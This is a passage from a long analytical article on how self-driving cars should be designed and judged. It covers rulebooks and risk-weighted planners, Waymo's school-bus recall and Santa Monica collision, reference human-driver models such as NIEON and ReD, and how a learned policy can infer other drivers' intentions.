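Supporters can answer that people can see a written priority, while a network trained on recordings may have a similar tendency that nobody has noticed. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that national or global regulations should set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate. Less critical numbers, such as how much room to leave beside a parked car, could come from local driving data, with the safety rules still ranked above them.

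The work of writing rules grows quickly with coverage, though. NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Sharing out risk

Under a strict ranking, even a tiny gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) add up weighted costs instead. Their planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each creates for every road user. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a safer one exists, and then follows the path with the lowest cost.

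Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where others will go and how uncertain each prediction is, so applying the written values depends on a learned forecast. Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of serious injury, given the masses, speeds, angle and point of impact. The researchers fitted the harm estimates to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

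For an acceptable path, the cost is the sum of risk, comfort and mobility:

J = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between road users. J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ. J_R discounts the risk to people who helped create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The weights w set how much each principle counts. If no path is acceptable, the planner ignores comfort and mobility and minimises J_risk alone.

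Suppose the automated car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. Passing close gives the automated car, the cyclist and the oncoming car risks of 1, 5 and 0 in 100,000. Moving further out changes these to 2, 3 and 2. The close pass has the lower average risk, 2 against 2.33, so a planner that only minimised total risk would choose it. But the average difference between two road users' risks is 3.33 for the close pass and 0.67 for the wide one. With equal weights on these two terms, and the others left aside, the close pass totals 5.33 and the wide one 3. The planner therefore chooses the wide pass, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the automated car's. It would do the same for any w_E above one-eighth of w_B.

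Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The benefit was less clear in the simulated crashes, where harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this partly to the small number of crashes.

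The researchers left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. That term may be the most controversial one. It would give slightly less protection to a pedestrian who runs into the road, partly to discourage people from exploiting cars that always stop. The researchers admit that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

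They also used equal weights only as an example and left the real values to public agreement. Even with equal weights, the result depends on the choice of the exponent γ. In the cyclist example, the risks are a few parts in 100,000, while the possible harm to the cyclist might be 0.3, so the worst-off term far outweighs the others unless γ is about 8 or more. A member of the public who voted for "equal weights" would probably not know that the exponent had determined which term mattered most.

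Later work leaves open whose risk counts more. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising the risk to its own car and minimising risk as seen from other road users' points of view, so that researchers can compare the results.

### Putting rules around a learned planner

Few people now propose to build the whole driving policy from written rules. A more common plan is to let a network drive and use rules to constrain it. Engineers can put the rules in the reward during training, which makes the network more likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it will. Xiaomi's policy still ran some red lights after the company added a reward for obeying them.

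The alternative is to check each path after the network proposes it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to Mobileye's model, cites a long-standing design for this called the simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor tests every path from the complex controller. If the path would keep a safe distance from each road user, the car follows it. If not, the simple controller takes over, usually to brake. The proof only has to cover the monitor and the simple controller, so it still holds after engineers retrain the network.

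The separate checks that Waymo and Plus say they run on planned paths seem to follow a similar pattern. Without figures on how often these checks reject a path, outsiders can't tell whether they catch rare mistakes or determine much of the driving. The planner that Distelzweig and colleagues tested reverses this arrangement and drives by rules by default. It did better than the learned policy alone, so rules can improve performance as well as safety.

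### The stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is one of the easiest traffic rules to write down, but Waymo's cars began to break it in autumn 2025.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. The software was also required not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The two requirements had coexisted without this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted others' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drove it on to clear the road.

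In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November they installed new software so that the cars no longer prioritised making way over staying still for a bus. The company filed the recall in December for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, also documented 19 violations and asked that the cars stay off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software. Some of the cars involved may not have had the software update yet.

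That can't explain what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past because it applied the right rule to that wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, records that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

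In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations don't capture every incident, since the first known case didn't lead to one.

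The case weakens any simple argument for rules. Waymo's engineers knew the law and had designed the car to follow it. A change in the prediction software then brought two sensible duties into conflict, and the car resolved the conflict the wrong way. Another such conflict appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, in which Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

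Defenders of written rules can still draw support from the school bus case. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in January were not Waymo's, so a policy that copied the traffic on that street would have learned to pass the bus too. The written law gave the school district a clear standard for counting violations. It also applied regardless of Waymo's average safety record. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who cited a far lower rate of pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers have but still announced the recall. Because the fault lay in a priority that engineers could name, they could change it within weeks.

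A stronger reply is that, by Waymo's published account, engineers corrected the ranking after the event, while rulebooks would have them set it beforehand and test it with every release. A test with a stopped bus and a car in its way might well have caught the August fault, but it would not have caught the assistant's wrong answer in January. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the other violations after the fix.

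## The case for using a good human driver as a yardstick

Traffic law has precise rules for some situations, such as stopped school buses, but for most of driving it requires only reasonable care. Courts work out what that means by asking what a good driver would have done. Some engineers and regulators want to judge automated cars in the same way. On this view, the car has to do at least as well as a good human driver would have done in the same situation. It doesn't have to drive like a person, and it doesn't matter whether it learned from recordings, from reward or from written rules.

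Average human performance is a poor standard for automated driving because crash statistics include people who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Measuring a fleet's crash rate also takes many miles of driving. With a reference driver model, a computer model of a human driver, engineers can assess a single event. They put the model in the situation the automated car faced and compare the two outcomes.

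### The legal standard

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and hand over to a person on request. Broadly, such a system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided, and the regulation's guidance includes a simple numerical model of that driver. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver notices once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h, the driver's own car travels about 19 metres between the driver noticing and the brakes beginning to act.

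The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 directs ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it contains no model of such a driver. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a broader regulation with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers will have to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The framework consists of Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185 and covers automation levels 3 to 5, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Bennett Jones. Cars must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and they may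 not rely on software that keeps learning on the road. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, from Connected Automated Driving, reports that the January draft also required cars to be free from unreasonable safety risk.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

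The phrase "competent and careful" is still open to wide interpretation. A British proposal from May 2026, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard, with allowance for national differences. A manufacturer could use a reference driver model or a description of the behaviour it expects, so two companies could meet the same legal test with different ideas of a good driver.

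### When an attentive driver would respond

Drivers respond faster when the car ahead suddenly brakes hard than when a hazard develops over several seconds. As Waymo explains in *Benchmarking AV Safety*, traditional methods of estimating response times don't account for this difference, so they make the modelled driver too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones. They also leave it unclear when to start measuring the response time.

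Waymo's first reference model, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict), deals with both problems. It models a driver who is sober, awake and always watching the danger. Waymo acknowledges that no human drives like this all the time.

NIEON measures a driver's response time from the first surprise. For each type of conflict, Waymo's researchers write down what a driver would expect at first and what turns out to be happening instead. If the car in front brakes hard, for example, the driver would first expect it to keep its speed. Annotators mark when the evidence against that expectation begins and when it is complete. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real driving, then predicts a later response the longer the interval between those two points.

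NIEON then brakes, and its deceleration rises by 30 m/s² each second until it reaches a maximum of 8.3 m/s², after about 0.28 seconds. The UN model takes more than twice as long to reach a weaker deceleration, so the choice of yardstick affects which crashes count as avoidable. NIEON can also swerve while it brakes. The program tries a swerve to each side as well as braking in a straight line, and rejects any swerve that would leave the road or hit a kerb.

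### ReD and the shortage of emergencies

NIEON models a driver who makes one decision and carries it out, but a real driver may brake, see that braking won't be enough and then steer. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo set out to model this whole process. Waymo calls the resulting model ReD, short for Reference Driver.

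Schumann and colleagues could have trained a network on recordings of human driving instead. Such networks already imitate people across many kinds of traffic, but they point out that the recordings contain too few emergencies for a network to learn from data alone how people behave in them. Waymo's scaling study, for example, used 447,000 hours of driving, or about 21 million kilometres at an average of 48 km/h. American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres, so the whole collection would contain about 26 crashes, spread over every type of road and conflict. Near misses are more common, but the same shortage affects any car that learns to handle emergencies only by copying people.

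ReD relies instead on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep surprise low. The theory treats a creature's preferences as expectations, so surprise includes departures from what it prefers. For example, a fish expects to be in water, and a driver expects not to crash.

The model begins with what a driver can see. It receives no distances or speeds, only the angle that the other vehicle fills in the driver's view and the rate at which that angle grows, which is called looming. For a vehicle of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, these are approximately:

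angle = w/d

looming = wv/d²

When a car 1.8 metres wide closes at 5 metres per second, its visual angle grows by 0.0036 radians per second at 50 metres and 0.0144 at 25 metres, so halving the distance quadruples this looming signal. The model cannot detect looming below a certain threshold, so it is slow to detect that a distant car has begun to brake.

Next, the model predicts what the other vehicle will do by generating many possible paths. Some are physically possible but unlikely, such as an oncoming car swerving across the centre line. A driver who planned for all of them would brake for almost every oncoming car. ReD therefore gives less weight to paths on which the other vehicle follows the rules less closely than it does now. If a car has already crossed the line, a path on which it stays there is not a departure from its present behaviour, so the model doesn't reduce that path's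 weight.

The model then checks its own plan against these predictions. A plan that looks likely to end badly produces surprise, which accumulates over time. The modelled driver keeps to the plan, extending it one step at a time, until the total surprise reaches a threshold, and then makes a new plan.

To find one, the program draws a batch of candidate plans, sees which are best and draws more like them. It considers only a limited number, because people under time pressure can't compare many options. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other costs 0.2 seconds. The modelled driver chooses the plan with the least expected free energy, which has two parts:

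expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

A plan has high pragmatic value when it keeps the desired speed, stays in lane, avoids harsh braking and steering, leaves a safety margin, and prevents a crash or makes it less severe. It has high epistemic value when it is likely to produce useful information, as when a driver edges out to see past a parked van.

Schumann and colleagues describe a run in which two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The modelled driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold for making a new plan, and the foot takes 0.2 seconds to change pedals. The car therefore begins to slow 1.4 seconds after the one ahead. If the new plan had not removed the danger, surprise would have kept accumulating and triggered another plan.

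### How closely ReD matches people

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human data in two situations, then tested it with the same settings in a third.

In the first, the car ahead brakes suddenly. Over 896 simulated runs, ReD's brake response times followed the pattern in earlier studies of human drivers, with later responses when the gap was longer. ReD also braked harder in more urgent situations, as people do. It tended to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones, which agrees with general observations of drivers, although nobody has measured how people choose between the two in enough detail to test the match.

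In the second scenario, an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane. Volunteers faced this in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. When the other car crossed at a steep angle, most of them steered towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they usually passed on the shoulder side. At an angle in between, most of them crashed, apparently because they couldn't tell where the other car would go until it was too late. ReD made the same choices and crashed in 82.3% of the runs at the middle angle. Its typical response times were close to the volunteers', but it steered at least half a second too late when the other car came only partly across.

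The third situation is the most important for judging ReD, because the researchers had not tuned the model on it. It came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, where a car from the right turned into the driver's path without giving way. Most people avoided the car when it had been waiting at the line, but many failed to when it arrived without stopping. ReD reproduced both results, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. This is good evidence that the model has captured something general about how people respond. However, each version had only 26 human responses, and all three situations involved one other vehicle whose path didn't depend on what the driver did.

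The researchers also removed parts of the model to find out which ones mattered:

| ReD without... | What changed |
|---|---|
| Gradual build-up of surprise | Much faster responses. No crashes with the turning car that didn't stop, but crashes in most runs where the oncoming car came only partly across |
| Uncertainty about the other car's path | No crashes with the oncoming car or the turning car |
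| The assumption that others follow the rules | Almost no crashes with the turning car, but far too much caution in ordinary traffic |
| The looming threshold | Earlier braking when the car ahead was far away |
| The time to change pedals | Braking about 0.2 seconds sooner |
| Epistemic value | Almost nothing |

The last row raises some doubt about the theory. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without epistemic value, ReD resembles an ordinary planning method from control engineering. These tests therefore support the model's mechanisms more than they support active inference as an account of the mind. The researchers keep epistemic value in the model because it matters when something blocks the driver's view.

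Several of the simpler versions avoided crashes that people didn't, which makes them worse models of people but not necessarily worse yardsticks. An automated car that crashed in 80% of the runs with the oncoming car at the middle angle would do slightly better than ReD. Yet some of the Leeds volunteers did escape, and a regulator might reasonably say that the careful and competent drivers were among them. Letting ReD evaluate ten times as many plans cut its crash rate at that angle from 82.3% to 51.6%, so a car that crashed in 70% of runs would do better than the first version and worse than the second.

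Schumann and colleagues give a reason not to set the standard by the best outcome. The versions that swerved early succeeded because the oncoming car kept coming. If it had returned to its own lane, an early swerve might have caused a head-on crash. A fair yardstick has to be based on what a driver could know at the time. But whoever sets the standard still has to choose how many options a good driver ought to consider, and data on ordinary volunteers can't show what that number should be.

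### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used NIEON to judge Waymo's software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. SAE published the study in April, but Waymo first released the results in 2022, so they describe the software of that time.

Scanlon and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records without knowing who would use the work. The researchers then left out vehicles that Waymo's software could not replace, such as those on roads with a speed limit above 45 miles an hour, which left 72 crashes.

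In an earlier study of these crashes, the software took the place of one of the drivers. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the collision, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. In more than half of the crashes it avoided in the responding role, it needed no emergency manoeuvre. For instance, it might have slowed down early for a car waiting to turn across its path.

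The comparison with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, covers only the 16 conflicts in which Waymo's software had to brake or steer hard. The software prevented 12 of the crashes, while NIEON prevented 10 and made five of the other six less severe. Overall, the software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk in the original crashes and NIEON removed 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk. It also did better than NIEON in each event.

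NIEON is a tougher standard than the original drivers, since police had recorded many of them as impaired. But a difference of two prevented crashes out of 16 is small, and all 16 crashes happened on slower roads in one city. The comparison is also limited because NIEON starts with the Waymo car's speed and position and models only what happens once the conflict begins. The modelled human therefore approaches every danger exactly as cautiously as the Waymo car did.

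Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to measure the emergency response by itself. It disadvantages Waymo if the company's cars approach danger more carefully than people do, because the modelled human, NIEON, also benefits from that care. The comparison also can't reveal when the cars approach too fast, because NIEON then does the same.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger at the school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that the girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles an hour (27 km/h) and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries.

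Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 miles an hour before it hit her. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company added that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, according to its "peer-reviewed model". Waymo didn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON.

The difference matters because slower impacts injure children less severely. But the comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. The car was in a school zone with a limit of 25 miles an hour, about 40 feet past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution in those surroundings.

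Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks a careful and competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by driving differently beforehand or taking another route. He told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects to companies that call a crash physically unavoidable without considering how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risks around them. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* calls his benchmark stronger than one based on a driver who is always attentive but no more than that.

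NIEON's braking figures give a rough idea of how much the approach speed mattered. A car braking this way from 17 miles an hour would hit the girl at 6 if it started braking about 4.1 metres before reaching her, and at 14 if it started about 2.1 metres before. At 17 miles an hour, a car covers the difference in a quarter of a second, so braking that much sooner could account for Waymo's whole advantage over the attentive human.

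| Speed before braking | Distance needed to stop | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car at 17 mph | 4.5 m | 4.1 m | Hits at 6 mph |
| Waymo car at 15 mph | 3.6 m | 4.1 m | Stops in time |
| Attentive human at 17 mph | 4.5 m | 2.1 m | Hits at 14 mph |
| Attentive human at 10 mph | 1.8 m | 2.1 m | Stops in time |

These figures assume that braking started at the same distance from the girl whatever the approach speed. If so, a human with slower reactions would have avoided her by approaching at 10 miles an hour, and Waymo's car would have stopped in time from 15. NIEON can't represent either case because it uses the car's actual approach speed of 17 miles an hour.

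Waymo's defenders can fairly reply that the car was well below the limit and that many people would have driven past faster. But that compares the car with ordinary drivers, and the legal standard refers to careful ones. The company's newer model, ReD, may help, since Waymo (2026) says it can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. The three published comparisons with human data don't test this, because each begins with another vehicle's dangerous move. A useful next test would be to have volunteers drive past a busy school in a simulator, with no child running out, and compare their speeds with ReD's. The NTSB had not determined the cause of the collision when it published its preliminary account in March.

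### Who builds the yardstick

All four researchers behind the fatal-crash study worked at Waymo, as did four of the seven behind ReD. Waymo builds the model, runs the comparison and decides which results to announce. After the Santa Monica collision, it published the two impact speeds, but Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that the company should also share the video and show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

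Waymo has answered part of this criticism. It has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, and it says it is working with regulators and SAE to agree on how to use such models. Outside researchers can now vary the number of plans the modelled driver considers, or how quickly surprise accumulates, and see how the results change. They can also check the model against the simulator data from Leeds and Guelph. ReD needs no human annotators, which removes one place where a company's judgement could affect the answer. But checking a particular crash still requires the car's own records, which the company holds. A regulator could fix the model's settings and run it on records that companies have to hand over.

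An independent yardstick may still not reflect how people drive. The researchers Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman have questioned whether the driver models in regulation match real drivers. The UN model's fixed response time is an obvious weakness, since people respond faster in more urgent situations. Scanlon and colleagues make the same criticism of such models when presenting their own.

Driver models can have much worse faults than that. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) reports a test of a published model against 3,279 lane changes from real motorway traffic. The researchers fitted the model to each lane change and then put it in the same conditions. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, and in the rest it kept unrealistic safety margins. Nobody had proposed that model as a legal standard, and it served a different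 purpose from ReD. But its results show why a plausible design isn't enough. If a model used as a yardstick crashes where people would not, it lets poor automated cars pass.

Compared with that, ReD's record is encouraging, especially at the junction where the researchers hadn't tuned it. Its response times vary less than people's, probably because every run uses the same settings and so represents one driver. That is a flaw in a model of the whole population, but it may be acceptable in a standard, which has to be consistent. Regulators would still have to decide which driver the standard should represent.

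### What crash avoidance leaves out

A car can avoid every crash and still be difficult to share a road with. Where the lane ends, a car that stops and waits for a large gap might do very well against NIEON or ReD. Neither comparison would include how long it waited or how many drivers had to brake behind it. In ReD's published tests, the other vehicle didn't react, so the tests couldn't show how considerate the modelled driver was.

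In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue that virtual testing focuses too much on collision avoidance and does not meet regulators' needs when they authorise and monitor cars. They propose a framework that also covers other aspects of good driving. It would assess behaviour in individual scenarios and overall, and testers could keep using it after the cars are on the road.

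Supporters of reference drivers can accept this and keep their method, because one test doesn't have to cover every aspect of driving. The new UN rules already require manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic law as well as safe driving. A regulator could use ReD for emergencies and other tests for everything else. The British proposal would permit this, because it allows manufacturers to define good driving through behaviour as well as through a reference driver.

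Waymo also expects to extend ReD to interactions between road users, which would require a much fuller account of what drivers expect from one another. Schumann and colleagues gave the model only a few norms, chosen separately for each situation, such as staying in lane or giving way at a junction. They note that such expectations depend on culture. For the merge, the model would need to include how small a gap local drivers accept and how they signal that they will make room. Recordings of ordinary driving contain far more of these encounters than emergencies, so developers of the yardstick could learn these expectations from the same data used to train cars to copy human drivers.

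## Whether learned driving represents what other people intend

Recordings of traffic show where drivers went and when they braked, but not what they were trying to do. A self-driving car at a merge has to infer what the driver beside it intends, because that driver may be slowing to let it in or to take the next exit.

Supporters of learned driving think a network that learns to predict other drivers well will also learn to represent what they intend. If drivers who are about to yield move even slightly differently from drivers who aren't, the network must pick up that difference to predict their paths well, whether or not anyone labels it "intent". GIGAFLOW's policy is some evidence for this view, because it learned to respond to an oncoming car's movements without ever receiving that car's goal.

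Critics reply that predicting a vehicle's path does not explain why it takes that path. A lorry with engine trouble and a patrol car holding back traffic may both drive slowly along a freeway, and a network could correctly predict where each will be over the next few seconds. Other drivers may overtake the lorry, but the patrol car is there to keep them behind it.

### Four meanings of intent

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intent", which researchers use for several different things. Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn left, and a driver approaches from the opposite direction. Her "intent" could mean her goal, such as reaching a petrol station on the corner, or her current manoeuvre, which is braking. It could also mean a commitment to yield, if she has decided to let the automated car turn first, or a deliberate signal, if she flashes her headlights to tell it so.

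Any of these can occur without the others. She may brake for the petrol station without intending to yield, or decide to yield and give no sign of it. Drivers also flash their headlights to warn people to stay where they are. Even after committing to yield, she may lose patience and go if the automated car hesitates.

Some of these things are easier to learn from recordings than others. The next few seconds of a recording show which manoeuvre a driver was making, and a longer clip may show the goal. A commitment is harder to learn because it includes what the driver would have done if the other car had moved sooner or later. Signals may be missing from the data when perception software reduces each vehicle to a box with a position and a speed.

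### What slowing reveals

A car can still infer a commitment from movement. Suppose that half of all oncoming drivers at this junction yield. Of those who yield, 60% slow down early. Of those who don't, 15% also slow early, for reasons of their own. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a driver who slows is going to yield:

P(yield | slows) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.375 = 0.8

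Seeing the driver slow therefore raises the probability from 50% to 80%. The result also depends on how common yielding is at that place:

| Drivers who yield at this junction | Probability of yielding if she slows | If she doesn't slow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 97% | 81% |

A driver who hasn't slowed down in a place where nearly everyone yields is still more likely to yield than a driver who has slowed down in a place where hardly anyone yields. A car trained in one city can therefore misinterpret the same movement in another.

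Even an 80% probability that the other driver will wait may be too low to act on. With the payoffs from the narrow street, where a crash was ten times as bad as going first was good, the car should go only when that probability is above about 91%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it from 80% to 94%, so it helps to watch for a moment longer.

A network trained on enough recordings can learn these probabilities without being programmed with Bayes' rule, so the supporters are right that prediction can capture much of what matters. But the 60% and 15% come from drivers responding to human-driven cars, and may not hold when the waiting car is automated and behaves differently.

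### Why recordings mislead about influence

A merging car also has to predict how the other driver will respond if it moves. Recordings show what others did when a human driver chose to go, and human drivers go when they have reason to think the other person will let them in.

In a hypothetical set of 100 encounters at a merge, the driver in the through lane has already decided to make room in 50. In the other 50, she hasn't, and would make room only one time in five if someone pushed in.

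| Driver in the through lane | Encounters | Recorded driver went | She made room | If the car always went, she would make room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had decided to make room | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Had not decided | 50 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 46 | 60 |

In the recordings, other drivers made room in 46 of the 50 cases (92%) where someone went. A network could learn from this that going makes other drivers yield. If the car then went every time, they would make room in only 60% of encounters.

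Statisticians call this confounding, because the other driver's decision affected both whether the recorded driver went and what happened next. The difference disappears if the network's input includes the cue the recorded drivers saw, such as the other car slowing slightly or a wave, and the network learns to use it, but not if the cue was a glance that the sensors missed. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they contain the same selection.

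A planner that ignores its influence on other drivers and treats their predicted paths as fixed may find no gap in dense traffic, because drivers often make room only after a car starts to move in.

### Planning around other people's responses

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the other driver's response inside the car's own plan. They first estimated what human drivers want with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain recorded driving. The planner then solves two problems, one inside the other:

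h*(c) = the human action h that maximises R_human(c, h)

c* = the car action c that maximises R_car(c, h*(c))

Here c is the car's plan and h is what the human does. For each candidate plan, the program calculates the human's best response and evaluates the plan by the combined result of c and h.

Some of the resulting behaviour looks like negotiation, although nobody programmed it. The car moved in front of a driver to make them slow down. At a junction where the researchers rewarded it for getting the human across first, it rolled backwards slightly. Volunteers in a driving simulator generally responded as the planner predicted. In later work, the group had the car edge towards a driver's lane to judge from the driver's reaction whether they were paying attention.

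If a car cuts in and counts on someone to brake, its safety depends on how accurately it models that person. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* tested a model of this type on real lane changes. The model came from an existing planner and had been learned by inverse reinforcement learning. It made the same broad choice as the human driver, such as whether to change lanes, in only 40% of its predictions.

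One likely reason is that people don't work out the best response to other drivers at every moment. In *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) had pairs of volunteers drive two simulated cars towards the same merge point. They made decisions at a few key moments and held their acceleration constant in between. The cars' starting positions and speeds largely explained who went first.

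### Social value orientation

Drivers also differ in how much they care about delaying someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure of this from social psychology called social value orientation. It describes a person by an angle φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other person's reward

At 0 degrees, a driver cares only about their own reward. At 45 degrees, both people's rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees, only the other person's reward counts. A negative angle describes someone who gains from another's loss.

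Suppose a driver in the through lane can ease off, which delays her by one second and saves the merging driver three. Easing off changes her utility by −cos(φ) + 3 sin(φ), where the angle φ sets how much weight she gives the other driver's time relative to her own. If she is purely selfish (φ = 0), the change is −1, so she keeps going. At 45 degrees it is about 1.4, so she makes room. The change becomes positive at roughly 18 degrees, so even modest concern for others is enough when she loses much less time than the other driver saves.

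The researchers' program estimates the angle that best explains each driver's movements, then searches for a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. On recordings of American freeway traffic, including these angles reduced the error in predicted paths by 25%.

This substantial gain came from representing something about drivers' motives instead of only extrapolating their paths. But the angle is fitted to movement, so it can improve prediction without being right about a driver's reasons. The program would rate a driver as generous if she slowed because she was looking at her phone. The same person may also be selfish when late for work and considerate on the way home.

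### Planning with uncertain predictions

A newer approach accepts that the car will often misjudge other drivers and makes it more careful when its prediction is uncertain. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, start with a network that assigns each nearby human driver a probability for each of five actions: keeping the same speed, accelerating, slowing, moving left and moving right. They measure how uncertain the prediction is by its entropy:

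H = −Σₐ p(a) × ln p(a)

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The program averages it over the surrounding drivers, with nearer ones counting for more, and calls the result ε. During training, it then assumes that the true probabilities may differ from the predicted ones by up to ε and uses the least favourable case:

target = reward + γ × (lowest expected future value within ε of the prediction)

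If one nearby driver can either yield or not, and the network predicts an 80% chance that she will yield, the entropy is 0.50, so training allows for a chance as low as 30%. If the network predicts 99%, the entropy is only 0.06 and the lowest chance is about 93%. At 50%, the entropy is 0.69, so the range extends to 0%. The policy therefore learns to hold back unless the prediction is confident.

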